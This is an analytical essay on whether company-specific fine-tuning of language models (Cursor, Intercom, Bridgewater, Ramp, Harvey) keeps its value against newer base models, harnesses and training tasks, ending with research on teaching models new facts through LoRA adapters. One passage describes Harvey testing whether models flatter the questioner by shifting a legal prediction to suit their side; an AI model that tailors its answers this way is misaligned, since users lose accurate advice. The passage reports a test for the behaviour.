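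Some compute achieves nothing, so specialised training's share of the compute doesn't measure its share of the value. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the model began to solve most of its problems during training, so the team had to find harder ones. If the team had kept using the easy problems, Cursor's share of the compute would have kept rising while the model learned almost nothing.

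The two contributions also depend on each other. Cursor's reinforcement learning would have failed without a pretrained model, because a model that never writes a working program gives the grader nothing to reward. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' methods likewise achieved almost nothing when they started from random weights. Without Cursor's training, Kimi would have stayed at 36 percent on CursorBench. The 25-point gain required both pretraining and Cursor's training, so dividing the credit by percentage would not mean much.

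Judging by the compute figures, a rival who wanted to repeat Cursor's work on the same base would need several times the compute that went into Kimi, unless it had better methods or trained on Composer's answers. It would also need training problems. Composer 2.5 used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Cursor has explained that it makes some of them by having an agent remove a feature from a working program, which the model must then write again so that the program's tests pass. Anyone can copy that method, but a rival would find it harder to build a similar customer base. Cursor also uses its customers' reactions as rewards in training, and releases an improved Composer as often as several times a day.

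The extra training also improved results on public tests. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3 percent on Terminal-Bench and 79.8 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, the latter almost seven points above Moonshot's own figure for the base. That is better evidence of a general improvement than Composer 2's 0.7 points. Yet Cursor still wants a stronger base, and is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), and the product took the name Grok Build in November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). Cursor expects the new model to bring "a major leap in model capability," which suggests that it does not regard the base as a commodity, although a company may also want its own base for reasons of supply or reputation.

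### Intercom's two points

About a week after Composer 2's launch, Intercom announced Apex 1.0, which replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 as the model that writes Fin's answers. Intercom mainly measures the resolution rate, the share of customers' issues that the agent settles without a human. In the company's tests, Apex resolved 73.1 percent, against 71.1 percent for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and 69.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Intercom also reported that Apex produced 65 percent fewer hallucinations (invented statements) than Sonnet 4.6, and that running it cost about one-fifth of the price of using the leading general models.

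McCabe argues that a business with 10 million customers would notice a two-point lead. The company's page for software developers, where Fin now sells direct access to the model, gives the lead as 2.8 percent, which is two points relative to 71.1. Intercom resolves almost 2 million issues a week and charges 99 cents for each, so resolving 2.8 percent more would bring in a little under $3 million a year. Its AI group had 60 people at the time and very likely cost more than that. The extra revenue would grow with the business, which was expanding quickly. But the lower running cost may well have mattered more to Intercom, which keeps the saving because it left its prices unchanged.

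None of this measures how much the training added, because the two points are Apex's lead over another company's model, not its gain over its own base. If the untrained base would have resolved 60 percent of issues, training added 13 points. If the base would have resolved 71 percent, training added two, and most of Apex's advantage would come from an open model having become good enough for the job. Intercom's announcement gives no score for the untrained base. The company told VentureBeat only that the base is an open model with hundreds of billions of weights. It declined to name the model for competitive reasons and said it plans to change bases over time. VentureBeat asked what the secrecy protects if the base is interchangeable.

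The most striking figure in the announcement has a similar weakness. One large gaming company's resolution rate rose overnight from 68 to 75 percent when Apex replaced Sonnet 4.0. But Sonnet 4.0 is older than any of the models in Intercom's comparison, so switching to a newer general model might have brought some of the same improvement. Fin's longer history also suggests that resolution rates can rise without a custom model writing the answers. Fin resolved 23 percent of issues at launch and an average of 67 percent by the time of the announcement. For nearly all of that period, other companies' models wrote its answers, while Intercom improved the rest of the system and, in the last year, trained some of the smaller models around them.

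According to Roche (2026), in *Fin Launches Fin Voice 2 With 24.5% Higher Resolution Rates*, Intercom had renamed itself Fin by June 2026. Its Apex 2.0 model achieves 8.6 percent more confirmed resolutions and 16.5 percent fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0. Fin attributes the improvement to a stronger base model and new post-training data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The change of base counts against the claim that pretraining has become a commodity, because open models differ in quality even if they cost nothing, and the company gained something by choosing a better one. It also means that Apex 2.0 no longer relied on the first Apex delta, whatever that had cost.

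### Paying less for the same work

Many companies are drawn to customized models because they are cheaper. A general model from a leading lab may already do the job but cost too much to use thousands of times a day.

The hedge fund Bridgewater wanted a model to pick out the documents its analysts should read. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, which Bridgewater published with Thinking Machines Lab in June 2026, describes six such tasks. In one, the model decides whether a news story is relevant and interesting to the fund's investors. A small company's first sale of shares, for instance, is financial news but rarely matters to a fund that bets on whole economies.

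Bridgewater first hired outside firms to label the training examples, but models trained on those labels did badly because many of the labels were wrong. It then trained a model on the faulty labels and had its own experts review only the examples where the model's answers differed from the labels. After reinforcement learning with the corrected labels, Qwen3-235B, an open model, reached 84.7 percent accuracy, compared with 78.2 percent for the best general model. The customized model also cost 13.8 times less per task.

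Bridgewater credits that saving to the model's smaller size. The untrained Qwen model is the same size, so it would have been about as cheap to run. The delta made the model accurate enough for the fund's investors, who wanted at least 80 percent accuracy before they would rely on it. The training is valuable here because it turns a cheap model that nobody can use into one that replaces an expensive service, which can be worth a lot of money even if the gain in accuracy is modest.

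Bridgewater's results also show how much a comparison depends on the prompt. The general models averaged about 50 percent when given only a brief statement of each task, and instructions written by the fund's experts raised them to the mid-70s. The trained model scored about 35 points above the first average but only 6.5 above the best prompted model. The experts could evidently put most of what they knew about these tasks into a prompt. Bridgewater needed training for the rest, which the experts could recognize in an example but not put into words.

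Ramp makes software for company finances. The main model in its spreadsheet product spent 17.8 percent of its tool calls opening tabs and reading cells before it could answer. Ramp and the training company Prime Intellect built a small model called Fast Ask to do this searching, starting from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion weights per token. Unlike Intercom's announcement, Prime Intellect's *How Ramp Used RL to Beat Frontier Models at Spreadsheet Search* reports the base model's score before this training. Training raised accuracy from 56.25 to 66.25 percent and cut the time per question by about a fifth. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.88 percent. Fast Ask became almost as quick as Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model. Prime Intellect says Fast Ask is also cheaper to run, but gives no figures.

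The ten-point gain over the base is more informative than the four-point lead over Opus. All the models answered without a separate stage of reasoning, which suited Ramp's need for speed but may have lowered Opus's score. Fast Ask's lead could also be luck, because Ramp's evaluations during training used 128 problems, which gives a score near 66 percent a standard error of about four points.

*Building Fast & Accurate Agents with Prime-RL Post Training* (Geist and Brown, 2026), Ramp's own account, explains where the gain came from. Fast Ask learned to format its answers so that the grading program could read them, and to plan its search so that it wasted fewer turns. It chose better which cells to read, though it didn't read fewer overall. A prompt with a few examples might have fixed some of the formatting, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would suggest. The training took 26 hours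 on artificial spreadsheets Ramp had generated, so a rival with the same practice problems could rebuild the adapter in a day or two. Geist and Brown consider the important work to be designing those problems, the tools and the reward.

### Tests that the seller wrote

Cursor, Intercom, Bridgewater and Ramp all sell or use the models they tested, and outsiders can't rerun their private tests. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* makes this point about Bridgewater's figures. Composer 2.5 has the best independent support. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents, at between a tenth and a sixtieth of the cost of the versions of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that ranked above it. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 also came first on one of Artificial Analysis's sets of hard programming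 problems. These results confirm that the product is good, but Composer 2.5 runs only in Cursor's software, so the ranking reflects the model and the harness together.

Some of Composer 2's measured improvement may be specific to Cursor's own benchmark. The model gained 25.3 points on CursorBench, which Cursor wrote, compared with 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 or less on SWE-bench Multilingual. A company that watches its own benchmark while tuning a model will tend to do best on that benchmark. CursorBench tasks come from the sessions of Cursor's engineers, and many concern Cursor's own code. Cursor chose the base model partly for its ability to predict that code, and tracked the same ability during continued pretraining. According to the technical report, the CursorBench tasks themselves were never in the training data, but familiarity with the code can still help. Alongside its summer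 results, Cursor disclosed that an earlier copy of its code had accidentally been used to train Grok 4.5, a SpaceXAI model, and had given that model an advantage of unknown size.

Cursor reasonably replies that customers don't pay for bug fixes in old open-source projects. The median fix in the public SWE-bench tests changes 7 to 10 lines, and the problem description is more than a thousand characters long. In CursorBench the median fix is 181 lines, with a description of 390 characters. In one task, an engineer complains that a program reported failure although its second and third attempts had succeeded. The model has to search the server's records, ignore unrelated warnings, and find that a build tool had translated one line wrongly, which made the first attempt's error reappear after the later attempts. Public problems and their solutions also leak into training data, which may inflate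 the base model's scores as much as its competitors'. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a related test, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory.

This reply succeeds if value means better performance. A model that handles long, vaguely worded jobs is worth more to customers who bring such jobs, whatever its results on other tests. Fit with Cursor's harness also counts, since that is where customers use the model. But the tasks still come from Cursor's staff, who write a particular kind of software in a particular style. A bank with 30-year-old code may see a smaller gain, and it would learn more from testing both models on last month's repairs than from any published score. Better performance also does not show that the delta contains new abilities. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes Composer's improvement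 over repeated attempts as a sign that it does, but that is a separate dispute.

The gain also has to last long enough to repay the cost of training. In Cursor's summer results, Composer 2.5 solved 56.1 percent of tasks at 44 cents per task. Moonshot's own newer coding model, Kimi K2.7 Code, solved 49.7 percent at $1.43, so Cursor's training had more than made up for its older base model. Moonshot's next general model, Kimi K3, solved 60.8 percent at its highest setting, but cost $2.70 per task. By the autumn, on a harder version of the test, Cursor listed Composer 2.5 at 27.7 percent and 68 cents, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a general model on its lowest setting, scored 30.9 percent for 8 cents.

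## The view that the lasting value lies outside the weights

When Claude Haiku 5.5 overtook Composer 2.5 on Cursor's test, Cursor still had almost everything that had gone into its own model, including the practice problems, the rewards, the record of customers' reactions and the editor the model worked in. It could reuse all of these on another base model.

On the third view of customized models, a delta usually loses its value sooner than the things used to make it: training data, rules for scoring answers, practice tasks and the harness. A company that still has those can make a new delta if it loses the old one. If it has only the delta, each new general model makes what it owns less useful. People who hold this view can accept that training produced Cursor's full 25-point gain and still say that the company should worry more about losing its practice tasks than its weights.

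### Why an adapter fits only one base

If a layer of the network receives a list of numbers x, then with a LoRA adapter it computes

y = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

The base model's earlier layers produce x, so the features that the rows of A measure are specific to that base model. For example, one row might detect citations of court cases by matching the pattern of numbers that this base model uses to represent them.

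Suppose another model represents the same features in rotated coordinates, so that its layer receives Rx where the old one received x. The old adapter would compute BARx and respond to the wrong mixture of features. To work as before, it would need AR⁻¹ in place of A and a similar correction to B, but nobody knows R. Models from separate pretraining runs differ by much more than a rotation, and their matrices often differ in size, which makes the multiplication impossible. After a minor update of the same model, the adapter may keep some of its effect because the weights stay close to the old ones.

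The tianpan.co blog post *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* mentions research on moving adapters between models without retraining, but concludes that in practice each new base model still requires a new training run. It compares a fine-tune to a private set of changes to an open-source program, which is easy to make but hard to carry over to every new release. A company that didn't keep its original training data can't carry its fine-tune over at all.

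If the base is closed, its owner can also switch it off. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, after three months' notice, and customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. The last customers who can still start new fine-tuning jobs will lose that option eight days earlier. OpenAI recommends that they move to GPT-6 Luna, which they won't be able to fine-tune through that service. Microsoft, which hosts the same models, plans to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 running for a year after it stops offering training on them. Two companies with identical training data could therefore lose their models many months apart because they chose different hosts.

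Nobody can withdraw a public base like this, because its users have their own copies. A delta on a public base becomes obsolete only by comparison with newer models. The post on tianpan.co calls the relevant quantity the residual lift, which one could write as

L = S(old base + delta) − S(new model + prompt)

where S is the score on the owner's own task. Training fixes the first term, while the second tends to rise as developers release better models. The post's advice is to give up the fine-tune once the lift is worth less than the yearly cost of maintaining it. Against Haiku 5.5, Composer 2.5's lift in the autumn was minus 3.2 points.

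### Harvey's first custom model

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, has been through this cycle and then gone back to training. Its early attempts at case law research used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and retrieval. Neither worked well enough, because lawyers doing this research need support for an argument, which a search for similar text often misses. According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, the two companies then built a custom version of GPT-4, adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data. They started with Delaware case law, then covered the whole United States.

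Lawyers at ten of the largest firms compared answers from Harvey's custom model with GPT-4's and preferred the custom model's 97 percent of the time. Harvey's co-founder Winston Weinberg said they usually preferred its answer because it was longer and more complete. People who judge answers side by side can give presentation too much weight, but Weinberg also reported that the model didn't make up cases and that the cases it cited supported every sentence.

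Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (August 2024) presented a test based on the time entries that lawyers write when they bill clients. One task asks for board resolutions approving the hire of a lawyer who is related to a company officer. Each task has its own scoring rules, which give points for what a good answer must contain and deduct points for errors such as invented facts. The score is the net points as a percentage of the points available. Harvey's own models scored 74 percent. The company didn't say how much of this came from custom weights and how much from the prompts and retrieval around them.

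The lead lasted less than a year. Harvey (2025) reported in May that seven models, three of them from companies other than OpenAI, beat the system it had originally tested. These models ran inside Harvey's software, which may account for some of the improvement. Harvey also announced, without mentioning the case law model, that it would add models from Anthropic and Google. It explained that general models had become better at legal reasoning, so it could concentrate on carrying out tasks, using each firm's knowledge, and working with users.

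Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Tops Harvey's BigLaw Bench Eval* (August 2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 89.22 percent, compared with 84.13 percent for OpenAI's earlier o3. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) put the general models of 2024 at about 60 percent and their successors at about 90. Harvey's system had led the general models by about 14 points before they gained about 30.

Gabe Pereyra, who founded Harvey with Weinberg, told other founders in his talk *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer* that post-training used to not be worth the trouble because any such work "quickly got absorbed by the next pre-trained model."

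BigLaw Bench remained useful after general models had overtaken Harvey's system. *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* (Grupen, 2026) describes how the company uses it, along with lawyers' preferences, to decide which model should do which job. In 2025, when many people worried that models told users what they wanted to hear, Harvey also used the old tasks to test for this. It asked models whether certain actions would trigger a clause in an investment agreement, first neutrally, then as the party hoping to escape the clause, and then as the party hoping to benefit from it. Lawyers had already agreed on the right answer, so Harvey could detect when a model changed its prediction to suit the questioner.

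But tests lose value too. Once the best models score 90 percent on a test, it no longer distinguishes well between them, and Harvey has since had to write harder ones.

### An earlier case from medicine

In an earlier case from medicine, Google fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 on medical questions, and in 2023 it scored 86.5 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Later that year, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, by Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft, reported that GPT-4 scored 90.2 percent without medical fine-tuning, using a prompting method called Medprompt.

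For each exam question, Medprompt found similar practice questions and put them in the prompt, along with reasoning GPT-4 had written that led to the correct answer. It then gave GPT-4 the exam question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and took the most frequent answer. A company might have used the same practice questions for fine-tuning. In Medprompt, they raised the score without any change to the model's weights, as one would expect if the value lies in the data.

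But GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 had different bases, so comparing them can't isolate what medical training added. Jeong, Garg and colleagues compared seven open medical language models with their base models in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024). They chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits the medical version can put its base at a disadvantage. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models beat their bases in 12.1 percent of comparisons, tied in 49.8 percent and did significantly worse in 38.2 percent.

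Medprompt soon became obsolete. In late 2024, Microsoft researchers found that OpenAI's o1-preview did better without it than GPT-4 did with it, and that adding example questions to the prompt could lower o1-preview's score. So software written around one model can also stop being useful with a newer one. The medical results are weak evidence about the customized models of 2026, because the earlier open medical models learned mostly from medical text and exam questions, while companies have more recently used reinforcement learning on long practical tasks.

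### Why Harvey started training again

Pereyra now thinks that post-training is worthwhile, because open base models have become strong enough to compete with the leading closed ones on a specific task after further training. But Harvey can't train on its customers' documents, which are legally privileged. Some final contracts are public, but the thousands of emails, drafts and side agreements behind them aren't.

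Pereyra's brother Julio, a lawyer at Harvey, found a way around this by starting from the answers. He listed the problems that a careful lawyer ought to find, such as a missing contract or two agreements that contradict each other. He then had a model generate files containing those problems, and the data companies Mercor and Snorkel helped make the documents realistic. Harvey can grade a model's memo by checking whether it reports the planted problems.

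The company built its Legal Agent Benchmark, or LAB, from invented client files of this sort. It has more than 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law, with over 75,000 pass-or-fail criteria. A task counts as passed only if the work meets all its criteria.

In June 2026, Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reported that full-parameter reinforcement learning raised the share of criteria met by GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model, from 85.3 to 91.3 percent. The share of tasks in which it met every criterion rose from 5.9 to 12.6 percent. These shares are low because each test task had about 56 criteria. A model that met each criterion independently with a probability of 91.3 percent would pass fewer than one task in a hundred. GLM-5.1 passed more because its failures were concentrated in some tasks.

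Much of the improvement had little to do with law. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) counts 185 criteria that the model newly met because it had learned to use its tools properly and always deliver the requested file. The model met another 243 because its calculations and figures were more exact (the untrained model would round 1.9 to 2), and 70 because it stopped inventing things that weren't in the documents. The trained model also read less. On one task about a proposed acquisition, it made 42 tool calls and met 80 percent of the criteria, while the untrained model made 104 and met 6 percent.

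Harvey released a new model, Harvey Tenet, on August 20, 2026, two months after Applied Compute's report, according to Moonshot AI's Kimi site. Tenet is built on Moonshot's Kimi K3, so Harvey had no use for the changes to GLM-5.1's weights, but tasks of the LAB type were useful for both models. In June, Fireworks AI, a company that trains and hosts models, had also used LAB tasks with a third base, Kimi K2.6. It fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 on the model's successful attempts at the tasks, and the number of tasks the model passed rose from 11 to 15 out of 100.

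### What went into Tenet, and what came out

Harvey trained Tenet with Fireworks. Tenet's delta is a rank-64 LoRA adapter on all of Kimi K3's attention and feed-forward matrices. Training took two months on roughly 150 Nvidia B300 chips and used about 1,750 practice tasks and no customer data.

A typical task has a request of about 50 words, written as if by a partner in the firm, and a folder of documents that mixes important and irrelevant material. During reinforcement learning, Kimi K3 attempted each task eight times, and another model graded the attempts. The reward rose with the share of criteria met and the number of underlying legal issues solved, and a perfect attempt earned a bonus. A smaller part of the reward favored short documents.

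Fireworks AI gives most of the scores before and after training, and Harvey adds those for PRBench:

| Test | What it involves | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB, held-out tasks | Producing legal work from a client's files | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts | Drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents | Long corporate law tasks by Mercor | 58.8% | 74.0% |
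| Redline Bench | Several rounds of contract changes | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| PRBench, hard questions | Professional reasoning in law and finance | 36.0% | 36.8% |

The last difference is not statistically significant. Tenet also showed little change on three older tests, LegalBench, CUAD and MAUD, in which a model answers questions about legal texts or finds clauses in contracts. So the training made Kimi K3 better at working through files and writing up the results, but its knowledge of the law stayed about the same. None of the outside tests in the table was in the training data, and Redline Bench ran in its makers' harness, so Tenet learned something more general than how to pass LAB.

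The headline gain is less certain than it looks, partly because the LAB test has only 120 held-out tasks. Tenet passed about 24 of them and Kimi K3 about 13. If the two results were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, roughly half the gain. The two-point gain on LAB Contracts is one task out of 50. Harvey ran its own test of Tenet but took Kimi K3's LAB score from an outside testing firm, whose setup differed slightly.

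That firm has since revised its test. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) removed 17 criteria that no model could meet, replaced a document that didn't match its task and improved the harness. With the same weights, Kimi K3 now scores 12.9 percent, about two points more than before. On November 19, Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.1 percent, and Muse Ember scored 25 percent at 12 cents per task. Tenet had cost $5.92 per task in Harvey's tests.

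Tenet isn't on the new list, and Vals AI warns against comparing scores from the two versions. As a rough guess, if Tenet had gained as much from the revision as Kimi K3 did, it would score about 22 percent, and five models would be ahead of it after three months. Most would still be behind it, including GPT-6.2 Astra at 16.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 5 percent. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer release than Tenet's base, scored 11.7 percent, slightly below Kimi K3. Some new general models may therefore overtake a customized model while others remain behind it, and a company that gives up its fine-tuning for the newest version of the same base could end up with a worse model.

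### How much of the gain belongs to the harness

If the lasting value lies in the harness, a model that hasn't been fine-tuned should do much better in a good one. Two of Harvey's experiments show how much the harness and the fine-tuning each added.

| Test | Before Harvey's new harness | New harness, untrained model | New harness, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX Agents (Kimi K3) | 58.8% | 67.5% | 74.0% |
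| LAB Diligence (GLM-5.2) | 43.8%, the best of all the baselines | 46.1% | 60.1% |

Harvey's harness, which gives the model direct access to the files through a command line, added 8.7 points on APEX Agents, and training added another 6.5. More than half of Tenet's apparent gain on this test therefore came from software that would have helped the untrained model too.

The diligence test gives nearly the opposite result. Before one company buys another, its lawyers search the target's contracts and correspondence for risks. In LAB Diligence, a single set of files can run to 80 million tokens, far more than a model can take in at once. Harvey and the hosting company Baseten built a harness in which a main model searches the files with code and assigns parts of the reading to other copies of itself, each with its own working memory. With this harness, GLM-5.2 met 46.1 percent of the criteria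 before fine-tuning and 60.1 percent after Harvey and Baseten fine-tuned it on its own more thorough attempts. The fine-tuned model is separate from Tenet.

The 2.3-point gap between the best baseline and the untrained GLM-5.2 doesn't measure the effect of the harness, because the baseline may have been a stronger model. In that case, GLM-5.2 may have needed a large gain from the new harness just to catch up. The 14 points gained from training are easier to interpret, since the base model and the harness were the same before and after.

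According to Harvey, the untrained model's main fault was delegating too little of the reading, and training largely corrected this. The model had to learn to use the harness's ability to delegate. A firm instruction to delegate more might have achieved some of the same improvement, but Harvey's announcement doesn't include that comparison. The training is also of little use without the harness, which gives the model something to delegate to.

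Applied Compute saw the same thing with GLM-5.1. It improved the LAB harness by shortening tool output, repairing faulty commands and reminding the model to produce the requested file. These changes greatly improved the performance of almost every model it tested, but GLM-5.1 stayed at about the same level until training taught it to use the tools.

A harness doesn't work equally well with every model, either. Harvey's setup for APEX Agents raised Claude Fable 5's score by 7.7 percent and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2 percent. The harness will probably stay useful longer than Tenet's adapter, but Harvey would have to test and adjust it for each new base model.

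### What a short lead can be worth

People who believe in specialized training can accept that fine-tuned weights become outdated and still think them worth making. A model that is useful for only eight months is worth training if it recovers its cost in three. Harvey trained another version of GLM-5.2 for its Review Table product, which answers the same set of questions about each of up to 10,000 documents. Its answers scored 3.6 points higher for quality and 12.1 points higher for citations than those of the strongest alternatives, at about a tenth of the cost per answer.

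The number of answers a trained model of this kind provides can matter more than how long its advantage lasts. Suppose it saves five cents an answer and customers ask for 10 million answers a month. The company saves $500,000 a month, so a $1 million training project pays for itself in two months. If a new general model matches it on quality and price after eight months, the company is still $3 million ahead. With 500,000 answers a month, the same project would lose $800,000 over those eight months.

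Retraining also becomes cheaper once the practice tasks exist. The company pays for the chips again, but not for inventing the client files, writing the criteria or finding a reliable grader. Applied Compute compared several models as graders for LAB and found that GPT-5 Mini agreed with the strongest ones more than 97 percent of the time. Using it and checking several criteria at once cut the cost of grading by a factor of 40 to 100. The next project can start from that result with any base model.

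This supports the third view's claim about what lasts, but practice tasks and scoring rules produce value only when a company uses them, either to choose among general models, as Harvey did in 2025, or to train its own. In the diligence test, choosing the best available model gave 43.8 percent, and training on top of the new harness gave 60.1 percent. A company that kept its tasks but never trained on them would have missed most of that difference.

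The lasting assets also may not need to be secret. Harvey published LAB, and had already shared data with the leading labs to help them improve their models. Pereyra's reasons were that outsiders find mistakes in a public test and that better general models improve Harvey's product. Sharing puts anyone who sells a customized model at a disadvantage, because the labs can use the same tasks to improve the general models that will overtake it.

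Pereyra expects the valuable data to be law firms' private records of how they work. Harvey doesn't train on these records and has so far only imitated them with invented files. Pereyra says the biggest open question about the data is how to close the gap between the invented tasks and what customers ask for. A model that writes a good diligence memo may do worse when someone wants help with an email, and Harvey can't look at customers' requests to find out why.

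## Whether fine-tuning can add new facts

Harvey's training taught Kimi K3 to work through legal files more reliably, but the model's knowledge of the law stayed about the same. Many researchers in 2023 and 2024 would have predicted this. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes a widely held view that models acquire knowledge mainly in pretraining, and that supervised fine-tuning can add only a limited amount. If this were true, a company could not use an adapter to teach a model its prices, procedures or past cases, and anyone who stole the adapter would not find that information in it.

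Much of the evidence for this doubt comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which found that a model learns unfamiliar facts more slowly than facts it already knows, and hallucinates more as the share of unfamiliar facts in its training data grows. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared training a model on a body of text with letting it look things up in the same text, and found that retrieval did better.

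*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two explanations for the hallucinations. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to answer "27 months" when asked how long a manufacturer's warranty lasts, a fact the base model hadn't learned. One explanation is that the model also learns to give definite answers to questions whose answers it hasn't learned. The other is that "27 months" becomes more probable everywhere, so it turns up in answers about other companies' warranties.

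In experiments from 2026, training added new facts to a model's weights quite reliably. This conflicts with the older work less than it seems to, because results depend heavily on how the trainer writes the material, what the test measures and what else the training damages.

### Reciting a fact and using it

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) invented facts to be sure that they weren't in a model's pretraining data. One concerns Zorvathine, a metal that melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. They tested each fact with five types of question, none of which appeared in training.

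| Type | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does Zorvathine change phase? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What does Zorvathine do below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How could someone turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a Zorvathine flask hold liquid nitrogen? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | Unlike an ordinary metal, how does it react to cooling? | It melts |

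Strict grading required the conclusion the question asked for. Lenient grading also accepted answers that only stated the relevant fact, such as a reply to the nitrogen question that gave just the melting point. A large gap between the two scores means the model can state the fact but can't draw conclusions from it.

Before any training, the model scored 4 percent on the lenient measure. With the fact in its prompt, it scored 91 percent. Retrieval would score roughly the same if it always found the right sentence, so training has to reach that score.

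O'Neill and colleagues then trained small Qwen3 models on the facts. They trained some models on the same statement repeated in two fixed formats, and others on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact in some situation, and contrasts with the ordinary rule. The lenient score was 26 to 28 points higher than the strict score after training on repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. Repeating the statement for longer, up to 192 training steps, kept recall high but did not consistently improve results on questions that required the model to use the fact. Some of the older pessimism about adding facts through fine-tuning may therefore reflect training on too few versions of each fact.

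### Why many versions of a fact help

A model trained repeatedly on the Zorvathine sentence learns to complete "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below" with the right temperature. Further repetitions then hardly change the weights, because there is almost no error left to correct. The model has learned to produce the temperature after one particular run of words, but training hasn't required it to produce the fact when a question begins differently, for example by describing a flask of liquid nitrogen.

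Now suppose another training text starts with the temperature and ends with the metal's name, and a third contains the question of which metal nobody should put in a freezer. The model needs the same fact to predict the important words in each text, but has to reach it from a different starting point. Weight changes that only fit the phrasing of one text barely help with the others, while changes that link the name to the odd melting behavior help with all of them, so training on each text reinforces them. Questions with answers also give the model practice in producing the fact when a user asks for it.

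This explanation is partly conjecture, but O'Neill and colleagues tested it. To check whether the varied examples helped only because they included worked applications similar to the test questions, they trained a model on 24 varied prompts that asked it only to recall or rephrase the fact. The gap between lenient and strict scores still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so the model learned most of what it needed to use the fact from varied wording alone.

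A company's handbook usually states each fact once or twice, and continued pretraining normally takes billions of tokens. Synthetic continued pretraining, which Yang, Band and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses this shortage of text. In their method, EntiGraph, a language model writes a large amount of new text about a small set of documents, and the base model then trains on that text. Many later recipes for knowledge injection (training meant to teach a model new facts) use the same idea on a smaller scale.

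In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on the contents of 15 recent machine learning papers and tested them with 450 questions, from simple recall to the logic of an argument. Another language model scored the answers against a rubric. An adapter for Llama-3.1-8B trained on only the papers' text scored 3.187. Adding questions and answers, summaries and rewritten versions that GPT-4.1 wrote raised the score to 6.822.

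The full mixture contained more than four times as many tokens as the original text, so some of the improvement could come from quantity alone. But the questions and answers by themselves, with about one and a half times as many tokens as the original, produced about three quarters of the total gain, with a score of 5.893. Qwen3-8B improved much less, from 4.587 to 5.662 with the best mixture. Questions written by GPT-4.1 also produced better adapters than questions written by the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

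The training answers need care too. In *Data Quality over Capacity*, Figuerola Hurtado (2026) trained adapters for a small Gemma 4 model to answer questions about 15 documents without access to the documents when answering. The training data had eight differently worded questions for each fact. Accuracy on new wordings rose from 57.7 to 85.7 percent after a clean-up that shortened the answers to one to six words and removed duplicates and trivia. The clean-up also changed the test, so some of the 28-point gain probably came from easier questions. Adding EntiGraph-style text did not improve accuracy further (82.1 percent with it and 84.0 without, a difference within the noise), perhaps because the eight wordings of each question already provided enough variety.

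### How many facts fit

Phone numbers are a good test of pure storage because general knowledge doesn't help a model guess them. Back and colleagues made up phone books of between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens and used them to train adapters with ranks from 2 to 1,024. Higher-rank adapters stored more. At any given rank, accuracy fell once the phone book grew too long, and this happened at shorter lengths for low-rank adapters. But the number of entries stored per trained parameter peaked at a low rank, so very large adapters used their parameters less efficiently.

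That suggests splitting the facts among several small adapters. On a 64,000-token phone book, a set of small adapters beat a single large one with the same total number of trained weights, provided the right adapter was active for each question. The set also beat placing the whole book in the prompt. In practice, software has to search for the right adapter, just as it would otherwise have to search for the right document. When Back and colleagues gave each of the 15 papers its own adapter and chose among them by comparing the question with the text, wrong choices made the set do worse than one adapter trained on all 15.

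Figuerola Hurtado saw a similar limit with ordinary documents. At rank 64, the share of known facts that the model answered correctly fell from 71 percent with 25 documents to 50 percent with 50 documents. Doubling the rank brought it back to 64 percent. Figuerola Hurtado attributes the fall to the adapter running out of room. But the adapter's 103 million trained numbers could hold roughly 26 megabytes at the two bits per number that Tan and colleagues measured with random tokens. A few thousand short answers need far less. Some other problem, such as a poor learning rate, probably made the facts hard to train into the adapter.

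### What new facts do to old knowledge

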